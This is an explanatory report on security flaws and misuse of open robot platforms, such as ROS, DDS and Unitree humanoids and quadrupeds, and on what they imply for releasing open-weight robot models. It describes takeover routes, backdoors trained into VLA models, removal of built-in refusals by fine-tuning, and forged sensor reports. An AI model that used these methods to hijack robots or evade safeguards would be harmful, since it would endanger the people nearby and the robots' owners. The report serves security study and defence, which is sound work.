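# What security failures and misuse of open robot platforms imply for releasing open-weight robot models

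## How an open robot model ends up moving a machine

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs robot movements. Some VLAs are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter their trained parameters (the weights). A downloaded model moves nothing until someone connects it to a machine. People often do this with machines and programs that many laboratories use, including low-cost arms, four-legged robots, humanoids and the Robot Operating System (ROS), the most widely used open-source framework for connecting a robot's programs.

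These shared platforms have a public record of security flaws, misuse and attempts at governance. The models are newer, so anyone deciding today whether to publish robot weights has few earlier releases to learn from. In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) date the first VLA, RT-2, to July 2023 and the first open generalist models to 2024. The platforms' history is the nearest thing to a precedent. Its value as a precedent depends on what the weights do inside a robot and what else must be in place before they have any effect.

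### From the instruction to the motors

Suppose someone types "pick up the cup" to a robot arm on a table, with one camera overhead and another on its wrist. The images and the instruction go to a vision-language-action model (VLA). Its developers started with a vision-language model, a network that learned from images and text on the web, and trained it further to produce movements. In Kadam and Parsa's notation, the VLA represents π(Aₜ | oₜ), the probability of a set of actions A given an observation o at time t. The observation consists of the current images, the instruction and the robot's own state, such as its joint angles. The output is an "action chunk", an ordered list of the next movements. Current models produce 10 to 50 movements per chunk, according to *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026).

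The model outputs each movement as a few numbers. *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), which adapts the open model OpenVLA to an arm used in 3D printing, uses seven: three to shift the hand, three to turn it, and one to open or close the gripper. A program that receives these numbers can check whether a movement is too fast or reaches too far, but it cannot determine from the numbers alone whether the hand is moving toward a cup or a knife.

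The model rarely runs on the robot's own small computer. Every model in the survey whose hardware was named ran on a single desktop or data-centre graphics card or on cloud processors, and embedded robot hardware ran at most a small helper program. Kadam and Parsa collected the figures below for some of the open models. Different teams measured them in different ways, so they are useful for a sense of scale but not for ranking the models.

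| Model | Parameters | Reported speed | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | about 6 Hz (times a second) | one RTX 4090, a gaming card |
| π0 | 3.3 billion | 73 milliseconds per chunk, 86 with the model off the robot; movements at up to 50 Hz | one RTX 4090 |
| GR00T N1 | 2.2 billion | 64 milliseconds per chunk of 16; movements at 120 Hz | one L40, a data-centre card |
| SmolVLA | 0.45 billion | not reported | consumer graphics cards or ordinary processors |

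When the model runs on a remote server, the robot sends it camera images and, as *Act on the Low Frequencies* (2026) notes, receives every chunk back as a message. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) describes a small installation of this kind. Its researchers fine-tuned the open-weight model π0.5 for an SO-101, a low-cost arm. Fine-tuning means training a downloaded model further on one's own data, for instance for a particular robot, and Kadam and Parsa describe it as the default way to adapt a VLA. The team aimed for 30 movements a second, at which ten movements last a third of a second. Later bench measurements gave 18.5 to 19.9 movements a second, so ten took a little over half a second.

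Larger robots can commit to a plan for longer. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* (2026) reports on a four-legged robot with an arm, for which the researchers settled on plans of ten movements at 5 Hz, or two seconds of motion. One-second plans had made the robot jerky because each new plan arrived before the last motion could settle. *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* (2026) explains that a longer commitment gives the server more time to compute but delays feedback from the cameras. If a plan is wrong, whether through model error or tampering, the robot can follow it for its full length before new camera images correct the course.

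A client program on or near the robot receives the chunks and sends them to the machine. In *ChunkVLA-AM*, the client runs on a workstation without a graphics card. It converts the model's output into physical units, smooths it, cuts off excessive values and validates each command before execution. The controller in *Scaling VLA Serving Under Robotic Execution Constraints* keeps movements in a queue and pauses the robot if the queue runs empty. Whoever sets up the robot writes these checks as ordinary code, separate from the weights, so a person who downloads the weights can leave them out.

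On many robots the next stage is middleware, the software that carries messages between a robot's sensors, programs and motors. In ROS 2, the successor to ROS, one program publishes messages on a named channel and other programs subscribe to it. By default, the Data Distribution Service (DDS), a messaging standard, carries the messages. *Seeing is Not Believing* (Shen, Geng and colleagues, 2026) describes the sequence for a pick-and-place task. The model turns the user's command into control signals, a publisher sends those signals to the robot, and another publisher sends camera frames and joint readings back to whoever is monitoring the work. The middleware passes commands along at whatever rate the client publishes them. On the four-legged robot in *From Tabletop to Walking Bot*, the arm took a whole chunk as a single trajectory, but the walking base accepted only commands for the current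 moment, so a small program kept sending those at 50 Hz.

ROS 2 also has an optional set of tools, SROS 2, that turns on identity checks, permissions and encryption. With these on, the receiving program can check which participant sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way, but not whether the movement in the message is sensible or a joint reading is correct.

The motor controllers come last, and they run far faster than anything before them. A controller compares where a joint is with where it should be and adjusts the motor to close the gap. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (Sabouri, 2026) gives 100 to 1,000 Hz for the loops that keep a four-legged robot upright, and puts the tolerable delay for an industrial arm's control loop below one millisecond. A VLA that produces output a few times a second is too slow for this. It outputs movement commands, which the controllers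 carry out within whatever limits the manufacturer or owner has set.

Hardly anyone supplies the whole chain. For the cup, the weights might come from the chip company NVIDIA, which offers its GR00T 1.7 model through LeRobot, an open robotics library from the model-sharing company Hugging Face. ROS is a project of Open Robotics and has nearly 1.3 million users, according to Washabaugh (2026), in *NVIDIA Isaac ROS 5.0 Advances Agentic, Open Source Robotics Development*. The arm and its motor controllers come from a robot maker. The laboratory that bought the arm usually does the fine-tuning and writes the client program. A company that publishes weights therefore controls one link and cannot know at release what the other links will be.

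### What is open in an open robot

The main open-weight families in late 2026 are OpenVLA, Physical Intelligence's π models, NVIDIA's GR00T, SmolVLA, MolmoAct, and two Chinese lines, LingBot-VLA and Xiaomi-Robotics. The newest releases in the Chinese lines, LingBot-VLA 2.0 (The News International, *Robbyant unveils LingBot-VLA 2.0*, 2026) and Xiaomi-Robotics-1 (TechNode, *Xiaomi open-sources embodied-AI foundation model Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, 2026), came in the summer. Several of the latest releases are world action models, which predict the coming camera images as well as the robot's movements. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) presented one with 7 billion parameters in September. On November 11, the video-generation company Runway released the weights of another, with 27 billion parameters. Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) mentions partners who had already run it on a legged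 humanoid, an industrial arm and a two-armed warehouse robot. A world action model's output reaches the motors in the same way as a VLA's, so decisions about release can mostly treat the two alike.

The word "open" does not mean the same thing in all these projects. It can refer to source code, weights, training data or access to the hardware, and a project can offer any of these without the others.

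Part of the training data for NVIDIA's GR00T 2 was available to the public before the model itself. *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026) introduced GR00T 2 on November 9 as an open world action model. A week later, *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reported that 100,000 hours of first-person human video from the training data were already public, and that the weights and code were due in December. NVIDIA again listed GR00T 2 among its open models on December 1.

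NVIDIA's *Isaac GR00T N1.7* announced a licence that allows production use, and presented this as removing a barrier for people who had so far tested GR00T only in research or prototypes. Before then, someone could have the model file without the legal right to use it in a factory. Open models also differ in how well they are documented. Kadam and Parsa point out that only the first GR00T version has a paper, so nobody can check the data and evaluations of the next three to the same standard. *From Tabletop to Walking Bot* gave two reasons for choosing MolmoAct2, its open weights and its open training recipe, which suggests that users notice differences in documentation.

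Outsiders can do different things depending on which part is open. Source code lets them read a program, look for flaws and fix them. Weights let them run a model without asking anyone and fine-tune it for their own purposes, but people can't check a model for problems by reading through several billion numbers. Published training data helps a little with finding problems, since it shows what the model learned from.

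A model's commands can reach a robot's motors only if the user has access to the hardware. Some manufacturers sell developer editions of commercial robots, such as the Unitree G1 EDU humanoid, with low-level access so that buyers can program them. A manufacturer can give buyers this access, which lets them command the joints, but keep root access, which is full control of the robot's computer, including the power to change or disable its protections. Models are also becoming more closely matched to specific robots. According to Kadam and Parsa, the training data for GR00T N1.6 included recordings of the Unitree G1, so a buyer of that humanoid can download a model that has already learned from the same type of body.

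Owners of developer editions could already program their robots before anyone published a VLA, so the relevant measure of a release is its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do. This risk will be close to zero for a person with no robot, but it could be considerably higher for someone who owns a programmable humanoid and has no robotics skills, because the weights substitute for those skills.

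### Who can do harm, and from where

Harm can enter the chain from four positions, and a protection that works against one may do nothing about another.

A stranger on the internet needs a route into the chain, and there often is one. Some research robots connect to their model over the public internet. NaVid, a navigation model in Kadam and Parsa's survey, ran on a remote server that the robot reached this way. Sabouri also lists connections between robots and their manufacturers' servers as possible routes. If a laboratory runs downloaded weights on its own computer and keeps it offline, a stranger can't get in through the model server, but any connection the manufacturer built into the robot remains.

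An attacker near the robot can try to get in through its Wi-Fi, its Bluetooth or the local network that its middleware uses. They can also try to influence its movements by standing in front of the camera, since the model bases those movements on what the camera picks up. Some flaws that only work at close range are wormable, which means that one compromised robot could compromise others without human help.

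The third position belongs to the supplier of code or weights. Setting up a ROS 2 robot often involves ready-made software packages from strangers. Shen and colleagues examined 4,429 such packages, distributed as Docker containers, and found that about 4,400 came from outside the major verified publishers. These accounted for 7.6 million downloads, a tenth of the total. The figures measure exposure, and the researchers stress that they do not show the packages are malicious. When the researchers tested a malicious package on an arm in their laboratory, it took control without root access and with SROS 2 switched on, because its code was already running inside the trusted system.

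A supplier of weights has a similar opportunity to attack, because it can train in a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen cue is present. *AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) showed in simulation and on a real arm that backdoors can be trained into open VLAs. In both cases, researchers attacked their own equipment, and nobody outside a laboratory was harmed.

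The robot's owner can misuse it without breaking in. The owner chooses the instruction, the fine-tuning data and the checks in the client program, and can command the joints directly with a developer edition. Encryption and passwords protect the owner's control, even when the owner means harm.

The same seven numbers produce the same movement whoever sends them, so security failures and misuse have to be distinguished by who controlled the robot. In a security failure someone takes control from the owner, while in misuse the owner is the source of the harm. If a stranger hijacks a robot to injure a third person, that is a security failure, even if it looks like misuse to the person injured. It is also a security failure if a laboratory runs a backdoored model in good faith.

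Security flaws and misuse also have different remedies. A security flaw can receive a CVE, a numbered entry in the public catalogue of known security flaws, and the maker can then repair it. Researchers who find a flaw commonly tell the maker first and publish after an agreed time or a repair, a practice called coordinated disclosure. Shen and colleagues took their findings to the ROS 2 developers, who discussed them at a project meeting. None of this helps against misuse, because the robot is doing what its owner wants and there is no flaw to repair.

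Open weights can both help and hurt security. An owner can run the model without depending on anyone's server, but an attacker can rehearse on an exact copy. Open weights also make misuse harder to prevent. A company that hosts a model on its own server can refuse an instruction or close an account. Once the weights are on the owner's computer, no company can block the owner's instructions to the robot, and the owner can try to train away any refusals that the developers built in.

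## Robot middleware that accepts commands from anyone on the network

The middleware that carries a VLA's commands to the motors will, by default, also carry commands from anyone else on the network. This is the oldest and best-measured weakness in open robot software. The design was sensible for the laboratories it was made for, but it stayed in place after those conditions changed.

### Why ROS began without identity checks

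The robotics company Willow Garage introduced the first version of ROS, now called ROS 1, in 2007. A central program called the master keeps a list of which programs publish on which channels. A program that needs camera images looks up their publisher through the master, then connects to that publisher directly. The master accepts requests from any program without checking its identity, and messages are sent unencrypted. A program that drives a motor has no way to check whether a command came from the laboratory's own planner or from a laptop in another country.

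According to *Scanning the Internet for ROS* (DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues, 2018), the designers of ROS left security out on purpose because they had no clear idea of the threats and did not consider themselves qualified to design against them. This was a reasonable choice in a laboratory with a closed network, where researchers swap programs in and out all day and identity checks would slow them down. The network was supposed to provide the protection, so every PR2, an early research robot that ran ROS, shipped with a virtual private network (VPN), which admits only approved computers.

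Nothing in the software enforced that arrangement, though, and a single router setting could undo it.

### What the internet scans found

To find out how often this happened, DeMarinis and colleagues at Brown University scanned the roughly 3.7 billion public IPv4 addresses three times between December 2017 and January 2018. They found ROS masters at 144, 122 and 102 addresses. Each scan found them in 28 countries, and more than 70% were at universities or research institutions.

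Most of these were not working robots, and many were simulators or masters with nothing attached. Brown University (2018) estimated that up to 19 were fully operational robots. It could not confirm the number because the researchers read only channel names and did not open camera feeds or send movement commands without permission.

The Brown team got permission to test Herb2, a robot at the University of Washington that its operators had put online for a demonstration. The team remotely watched its camera at about 1.5 images a second, read its joint angles, made it play sounds and moved its neck. Playing sounds was easy because the laboratory had published the code for it. Moving the neck took longer because the laboratory had never released the message format, and the robot rejected anything that didn't match. The researchers had to ask for the file that defined the format, though they thought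 an outsider might be able to reconstruct it. The laboratory told them afterwards that some neck positions would have damaged the robot.

The scans also found two of the team's own robots, a drone and a two-armed Baxter. The researchers knew enough about the problem to look for it, but they had made the same mistake as the owners of the other exposed robots. They had opened a route to the Baxter for a remote experiment and forgotten to close it, so strangers could have reached it for several months. When they tested it, they found that an outsider could send joint positions and change the settings that keep the arm steady, but could not see through the cameras.

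Chen, Der and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, repeated the scanning at the University of California, Irvine. Their three scans between September and November 2023 found 202, 196 and 185 ROS 1 systems, an average of about 194, which was nearly 60% higher than Brown's average of 123. The share of systems at research institutions had fallen from about 70% to about 35%.

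Most of the increase came from cleaning robots, which averaged 57 systems per scan and were absent from the Brown results. Without them the totals were 146, 131 and 135, not far above the earlier ones. The percentages also imply that exposure at research institutions fell from roughly 86 systems per scan to roughly 68. Laboratories may have become more careful, or they may have moved to ROS 2, which the Irvine scans did not cover. The problem had spread beyond people who chose ROS to people who bought a vacuum cleaner and probably did not know it ran ROS.

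These counts could be too high or too low. Chen and colleagues classed a system as probably physical if it showed no sign of a simulator, and they couldn't identify the type of machine for about 82 systems per scan. Internet scans also don't normally detect robots behind an ordinary home or office router, yet anyone on the same Wi-Fi may be able to reach them.

### Whether anyone was hunting for robots

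To find out whether anyone was trying to exploit robots left open to the network, Chen and colleagues set up 38 honeypots, decoy computers that record whoever contacts them, on cloud servers around the world. Each ran a simple example program in both ROS 1 and ROS 2. During November and December 2023, the honeypots received more than 4,000 packets from over 220 addresses.

Some of this traffic may have been hostile, but it targeted software other than ROS. More than 400 packets looked like attempts to reach remote-desktop services, and one address tried to exploit a well-known flaw in server software. None of the traffic to the ROS 1 decoys used the protocol needed to talk to a ROS master. The ROS 2 decoys attracted scanners looking for ROS 2. Most of that traffic came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, and some from the Technical University of Denmark. The researchers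 found no malicious scan aimed at ROS.

The best public evidence about attackers' behaviour is reassuring. Robots had been exposed on the internet for at least six years, and researchers had said so publicly, yet a worldwide set of decoys detected nobody looking for such robots. The Brown team had earlier run a single listening computer during its own scans and recorded no visitors other than itself.

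The honeypot study has limits. The decoys ran for less than two months, and someone looking for a real robot would have had little interest in a tutorial program on a cloud server. Intruders could also go unnoticed on real robots, since the Herb2 test showed that an outsider can watch a robot's camera without its owner knowing. The result is three years old, so it would not show whether attacks have become easier since 2023. IOActive (2026), a security company, argued in April that attackers no longer need specialist knowledge of ROS. The company has an interest in that conclusion, which concerns how easy an attack would be, not how many people have tried.

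Other scans have looked for DDS rather than ROS 1 masters. Maggi, Vosseler and colleagues, in *A Security Analysis of the Data Distribution Service (DDS) Protocol*, received answers from 643 hosts in 34 countries over a month of scanning. Yaben, Lundsgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Towards identifying neglected, obsolete, and abandoned IoT and OT devices*, found 708 DDS participants behind 233 addresses in December 2023. They work at the Technical University of Denmark, so theirs was probably the scan that the Irvine decoys picked up.

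Neither figure is a count of robots, because DDS also runs in railways, air-traffic control and hospital scanners. More than half of the participants in the Danish results used an older DDS product, OpenSplice. The two teams used different methods, so the drop from 643 to 233 does not establish a trend. The Danish scan appears to be the latest published count of its kind, and no one seems to have published a count of ROS 2 robots open to the internet.

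### What SROS 2 adds, and why it stays off

ROS 2 has no master; its programs find one another by announcing themselves on the network, so no single computer can bring the whole system down. But by default, ROS 2 still sends messages in plain text, as Deng, Xu and colleagues (2022) note in *On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2*, and any program that can reach the network can join.

To secure a robot with SROS 2, its owner first creates a certificate authority, whose signature all the robot's programs will recognise. Each participant, usually one program, then receives a pair of cryptographic keys, a certificate that ties its public key to its name, and two signed files. One file sets rules for the whole network, such as whether unauthenticated programs may join. The other lists the channels the participant may publish to and those it may read. The programs check each other's certificates, then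 encrypt what they send.

In the example of the robot arm and the cup, the owner could let the VLA's client program read the cameras and publish arm movements, but let a monitoring screen only read. A stranger's laptop would have no certificate and could not join. Someone who took over the monitoring screen could not use its certificate to move the arm.

These security features are optional. Ubuntu's *Robotics security* lists a master switch for them and a choice between permissive and strict enforcement. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how many people turn the switch on. *RIPA* (2026), a study of attacks on ROS 2 robots controlled by language models, describes ROS 2 without DDS security as "the common configuration in practice", but states this as an assumption. The assumption is plausible because enabling security takes extra work.

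Securing robot middleware takes a roboticist considerable work. According to Ubuntu's guide, the average roboticist may not be familiar with certificates and permission files. *SROS2* (Mayoral-Vilches, White and colleagues, 2022) describes security tools designed to be easy to use and demonstrates them on a small wheeled robot running standard navigation software. The tools can generate the keys and files, but somebody still has to decide what each program may do, and update those decisions whenever the programs change.

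Security features also slow communication somewhat. *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) measured how much performance is lost to encryption on wired and wireless networks, so that developers could balance security against speed. A VLA that sends a chunk of movements every few hundred milliseconds can probably tolerate a small delay on its commands, though camera images are much larger and take longer to encrypt. Speed is therefore a weaker reason to leave security off for a VLA than for a program that corrects a joint a thousand times a second.

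Developers wrote security protections for ROS 1 but left users to turn them on. ROS 1 eventually got a security add-on, SROS, which its own developers called "highly experimental" in 2018. *Securing Swarms* (2025) still describes such add-ons as too poorly developed and maintained to protect ROS 1 adequately. Rosbridge, a program that connects ROS robots to web applications, offered encryption and access controls, but DeMarinis and colleagues found that all of them were disabled by default.

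In *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) blames manufacturers for taking no responsibility for security and passing the burden to users. The cleaning robots support this view. A graduate student can learn to set up certificates, but the owner of a robot vacuum has no practical way to turn on protection that the manufacturer left off.

### Flaws that remain when protection is on

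Switching on SROS 2 would stop most of what the Brown team did. It would not repair mistakes in the code underneath, and in 2021 Maggi and colleagues found a good many. They examined the six most common DDS products, largely by feeding them huge numbers of malformed inputs and watching for failures. The work produced 13 CVEs, which fall into four groups:

- Four came from the way participants discover one another. An attacker could forge a sender's address and make DDS programs flood somebody else with replies.
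- One let a malformed message exhaust a program's resources.
- Four were errors in handling malformed network messages. They could crash a program and, in some cases, might let an attacker run code.
- Four were errors in reading configuration files, which put developers and the companies that assemble robots at risk.

The discovery weakness is the hardest of these to fix because it lies in the DDS standard. DDS security does not protect discovery information, so SROS 2 would not have fixed it. The makers could limit the flooding, but according to Maggi and colleagues a full repair requires changing the standard. Most of the other flaws were patched, though the researchers still listed two as unpatched, both in the closed-source product GurumDDS. People who buy robots built on DDS, including Unitree's, can inherit flaws of this kind from a component they did not choose.

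These findings set off a heated public argument. Alias Robotics, a robot security company whose co-founder had worked on the study, announced that more than 650 devices were vulnerable and warned of "devastating consequences". Open Robotics told Robotics 24/7 that most or all of the issues had been addressed and that nobody had documented an attack using them. It added that the flaws were in individual vendors' DDS products, not in ROS or the DDS standard. Three were in a product that ROS 2 did not support, and others were in one that few people used. Alias Robotics replied that some fixes did not work and that it could still exploit several flaws in the development version of ROS 2.

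Open Robotics had the better argument about how much danger ordinary users faced. The figure of 650 seems to be based on hosts that answered an unsolicited message, many of which had nothing to do with robots. Maggi and colleagues could identify only 68 as running outdated DDS software, although most of the others gave no version number. But if the researchers' account of the discovery weakness is right, Open Robotics was wrong about the standard. A robot's owner also gains little from learning that the flaw is in a vendor's library rather than in ROS, since the robot runs both.

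Deng and colleagues looked for a different kind of mistake, in the logic of SROS 2 itself. ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, so they first extracted the functions that handle communication between programs and wrote a simplified formal model of them. They then defined rules the system should never break, such as that a program must not receive messages from a channel it has no permission to read. Finally, they used a model checker, which systematically explores the states a system can reach, to search for sequences of events that would break those rules.

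The study found four flaws that could let a participant with a valid certificate send messages to programs it had no right to command, read confidential messages, or learn about the security settings. It confirmed the flaws in simulation and on real robots. Open Robotics acknowledged them and adopted a suggested mitigation.

All four assume that the attacker already controls one robot in a group that trusts it. They matter a great deal in a warehouse where several companies' robots share a network, and much less for one arm on a laboratory bench. The study is also a good argument for openness, because outsiders had to read the security code to model it. Maggi and colleagues' work had a similar benefit, since all three open-source DDS products they studied had entered a programme of continuous automated testing by November 2021.

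### When an authenticated message is false

Even if the owner has turned on SROS 2 and installed every patch, and the cryptography works perfectly, a program may still sign a message reporting something that didn't happen.

Shen and colleagues ran a malicious package on their laboratory arm that took over its movements and replaced the reports it sent back. In 100 trials with SROS 2 and 100 without, the arm did something unauthorised while the operator's screen showed it picking and placing an object as usual. SROS 2 signed and encrypted the false reports like any others. The researchers also tried four automated checks on the joint readings, and the best caught only 13% of the forgeries.

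The program that chose the arm's movements also received the false readings, so it went on planning for a situation that no longer existed. A VLA in that position might behave exactly as its developers intended and still be useless as a safeguard, because it would be responding to data the attacker had faked.

The attack works only if the owner first installs the malicious package. The observer it fooled had no independent view of the robot, whereas a person standing beside the arm would have noticed immediately. Faking several live cameras at once would have been impractical, and the researchers forged only still images of the finished task.

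Shen and colleagues propose that a protected chip in each sensor sign every reading as it is taken, before ordinary programs can alter it. An observer could then detect false reports, but signing alone would not stop the arm from moving, because commands to the motors would still pass through the compromised software.

### What a VLA inherits from its channel

A VLA cannot check where its inputs come from. It treats any image it receives as the camera's view and any instruction as the user's. The motor controller likewise treats any command it receives as the model's output. Even the safest model therefore won't protect the robot if a stranger can publish on the channels that carry these messages. The Brown researchers, for example, moved Herb2's neck without having to deceive any model.

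This exposure therefore exists whether or not the weights are released, but releasing them could increase the number of people exposed. If a downloaded model lets people without robotics training run a programmable arm, more robots will end up on home and office networks with their default settings. The cleaning robots illustrate this risk, though nobody has shown that anyone attacked them.

Publishing a model may also remove an accidental protection, an unfamiliar message format. Outsiders could not at first control Herb2's neck because only the laboratory knew the format of its messages. A popular VLA usually comes with public example code, and robots that run that code unchanged will use the same message formats, so a laboratory can't count on its own being unusual. The loss is modest, because many ROS message formats are already public and this kind of secrecy only delays a determined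 attacker.

The link between a robot and a remote model also needs protecting, because it may run outside ROS 2 and SROS 2 covers only ROS 2 messages. In its *State of the Internet 2026 Preview*, Censys (2026) counted over 294,000 internet addresses exposing AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Most of these are not robots, but a laboratory that sets up a model server in a hurry can expose it in the same way.

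A company that publishes weights can't configure its users' networks, but it chooses the defaults in any example client and server it releases with the weights. By default, those programs could accept connections only from the same computer, and require a credential once the user opens them to others. A student with one robot arm and one computer would hardly notice. A laboratory with a remote server would have some extra work, and the history of SROS 2 suggests that many laboratories will skip that work if the software runs without it.

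## Takeover flaws and data collection in shared humanoid and four-legged platforms

Many robot makers use ROS and DDS and add their own software for phone apps, Wi-Fi setup, cloud accounts, remote access and updates. Since 2025, security researchers have found serious flaws in all of these additions on robots from Unitree, a Hangzhou company that sells four-legged robots and humanoids at prices a university laboratory can afford.

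Low prices also partly explain why most public cases involve Unitree. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of Alias Robotics, said in IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) that researchers concentrate on the company because its robots are available and affordable. Those qualities also attract the people most likely to run a downloaded VLA. Unitree (2026) reported shipping more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025. Universities, research institutions and individual developers bought 74% of the humanoids it sold that year, according to Humanoid Guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions* (2026), citing the news site Tech Times.

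### The remote-access service in the Go1

The Go1 is a four-legged robot that Unitree released in 2021 and no longer makes. Two security researchers, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre, were tinkering with their own Go1s when they found a program that let someone connect to the robot over the internet. The program started automatically with the robot and opened a tunnel, a connection that gets past a router that would normally block outsiders. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-2894* (2025), an advisory from a hackers' group in Austin that can assign CVE numbers, classes the program as hidden functionality. The robot's documentation did not mention it, and owners never chose to turn it on.

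Anyone with a valid key to the tunnel service could reach connected robots from anywhere. The researchers recovered such a key and identified 1,919 Go1s that had connected to the service, mostly from Chinese addresses, according to CyberInsider's *Remote access backdoor discovered in Chinese robot dog Unitree Go1*. Axios' *Chinese robotics manufacturer left backdoor in product* (2025) reports that outsiders could see where the robots were and watch live video without logging in. Outsiders could also take full control if the owner had not changed the default password, and could use the tunnel to get into the rest of the owner's network.

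Robots at MIT, Princeton and Carnegie Mellon may have been vulnerable at some point, but Makris and Finisterre tested the flaw only on each other's machines. Axios called the vulnerability critical, while AHA! tentatively scored it 6.1 out of 10, a medium rating that takes into account that an attacker first needed a key.

Unitree acknowledged the flaw but denied that it was a backdoor. In a statement printed in TechBullion's *Unitree Robotics Responds to Cybersecurity Issues about Go1 Robot*, the company said that the service was meant to let customers operate their robots remotely, that very few Go1s were online, and that hackers had illegally obtained a key held by an outside cloud provider. It added that it had hidden nothing, because anyone who logged in to the robot could see the files. This argument is weak because few owners search a robot's file system. The provider's role does not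 excuse Unitree either, because Unitree chose the service and set it to start automatically.

This evidence does not establish intent. Makris told Axios that he could not say whether Unitree had meant to create a surveillance tool or had programmed badly. US Representative John Moolenaar nevertheless called the flaw intentional.

### UniPwn and the firmware that several models share

In September 2025 Makris and Finisterre published UniPwn, a set of flaws in the Go2 and B2 four-legged robots and the G1 and H1 humanoids. To set up one of these robots, the owner uses a phone to send it a Wi-Fi network's name and password over Bluetooth. Every robot encrypted this exchange with the same key, and anyone who knew the key could pass the identity check. The set-up program could also run operating system commands inserted into the Wi-Fi details. An attacker within Bluetooth range, about 30 metres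 according to Humanoid Guide, could therefore get root access.

The researchers' published demonstration only restarted the robot. Makris told IEEE Spectrum that an attacker could do much more, such as hide a program in the robot's start-up routine and block new firmware. The owner could not then rely on an update to remove the intruder. He was also concerned that police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2.

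The flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids because they run related software. NIST (2025), which maintains the US database of software vulnerabilities, traces all of Unitree's firmware to a single codebase, MIT Cheetah, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) found that a fifth model, the R1 humanoid, used the same keys. Separately, *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reported a fixed key and weak checks during set-up in the Go2.

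### More flaws in the G1 and Go2

The next public finding came in December 2025, when three researchers from Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, described a flaw in the G1's handheld radio remote that did not involve Bluetooth or Wi-Fi. According to heise's *39C3*, a report on their talk at a hacker congress in Hamburg, the remote sends its commands without encryption and with very little authentication. The researchers played a recording of themselves controlling a G1 without having had physical access to it or knowing its pairing password.

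One of them, Qu Shipei, had already demonstrated a takeover to a reporter. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes a Unitree humanoid that stopped responding to its controller after about a minute, then rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. The staged test showed that an attacker could turn a network flaw into a physical threat.

Two flaws in the Go2, both found by Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng, followed in February 2026. In the more serious one, a case of the open DDS channels described earlier, the robot accepted new programs from anyone on its local network. GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026) explains that such a program ran with root access once someone pressed a button on the controller, and that it survived a restart. In the other, the robot ran programs that owners had written in Unitree's Android app, but did not first check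 whether anyone had altered them. The security company VulnCheck describes this flaw in *Unitree Go2 Mobile Program Tampering Enables Root RCE* and rated it medium in severity.

Makris reported a different weakness the same month, in how Unitree protects firmware updates. Outsiders could obtain the key material, so a robot might trust an altered update. NIST's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) lists the flaw as apparently affecting every model Unitree then sold, but reports that there was no publicly known way to install an altered update without the robot's owner noticing. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) warns that anyone who found such a method could combine it with this flaw to modify robots already in use at will.

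In August 2026 Laflamme disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, the developer edition of Unitree's G1 humanoid. Each could give an attacker root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement. One required a connection to the robot's network, where a service let users upload a file without authentication to a location where it could run. The other started over Bluetooth. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), this attack required a key specific to the robot, which Unitree's cloud service gave to anyone with a Unitree account without checking who owned the robot. A memory error in the robot's Wi-Fi set-up then gave the attacker root access.

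Laflamme spent about three months on this work. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do, including spying through the camera and microphones, turning off collision detection, and replacing the AI models on the robot. The G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), so it could hurt someone by walking into them. Paganini says the flaws affect any G1, but The Hacker News notes that nobody has confirmed them beyond the EDU edition.

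### Which of the flaws Unitree has repaired

The table shows the state of repairs as far as outsiders could establish it by early autumn 2026.

| Flaw | Unitree's response | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Go1 remote-access service | Changed the key and closed the service in March 2025, according to its statement in TechBullion | The program stays on the robot unless the owner disables it, as AHA! recommends |
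| UniPwn | Announced in September 2025 that most fixes were complete and would follow soon | A year later, researchers had not documented a public patch, according to Humanoid Guide |
| G1 radio remote | Told the researchers that only the next generation of hardware could close it | Existing G1s keep the flaw |
| Go2 programs sent over the network | Apparently repaired the standard robot after version 1.1.9 | The EDU edition still had the flaw at version 1.1.11 |
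| Firmware-update key | No public repair | The flaw appeared to affect all current models in February 2026 |
| G1 EDU, over the network | Paid Laflamme a $1,000 reward | Nobody outside Unitree has confirmed a repaired firmware version |
| G1 EDU, over Bluetooth | Added an ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026 and paid a $4,000 reward | Nobody outside Unitree has confirmed a repaired firmware version |

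Unitree's clearest repairs were on servers, where a single change protected every robot. Firmware repairs are harder to assess because each owner has to install them, and outsiders need to know which version contains them. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal* lists all G1 EDU firmware up to version 1.5.2 as affected, but no later version is confirmed to fix the flaw.

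Unitree may have improved the Bluetooth set-up after UniPwn. In 2025 one key worked on every robot, whereas Laflamme needed a key for the specific G1 EDU that he attacked. This suggests that Unitree had replaced the shared key, at least on that model, but then gave the new keys to people who should not have had them. Anyone who collected a robot's key before July 2026 may still be able to use it, since the new check only stops further requests.

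### Why one mistake reached so many robots

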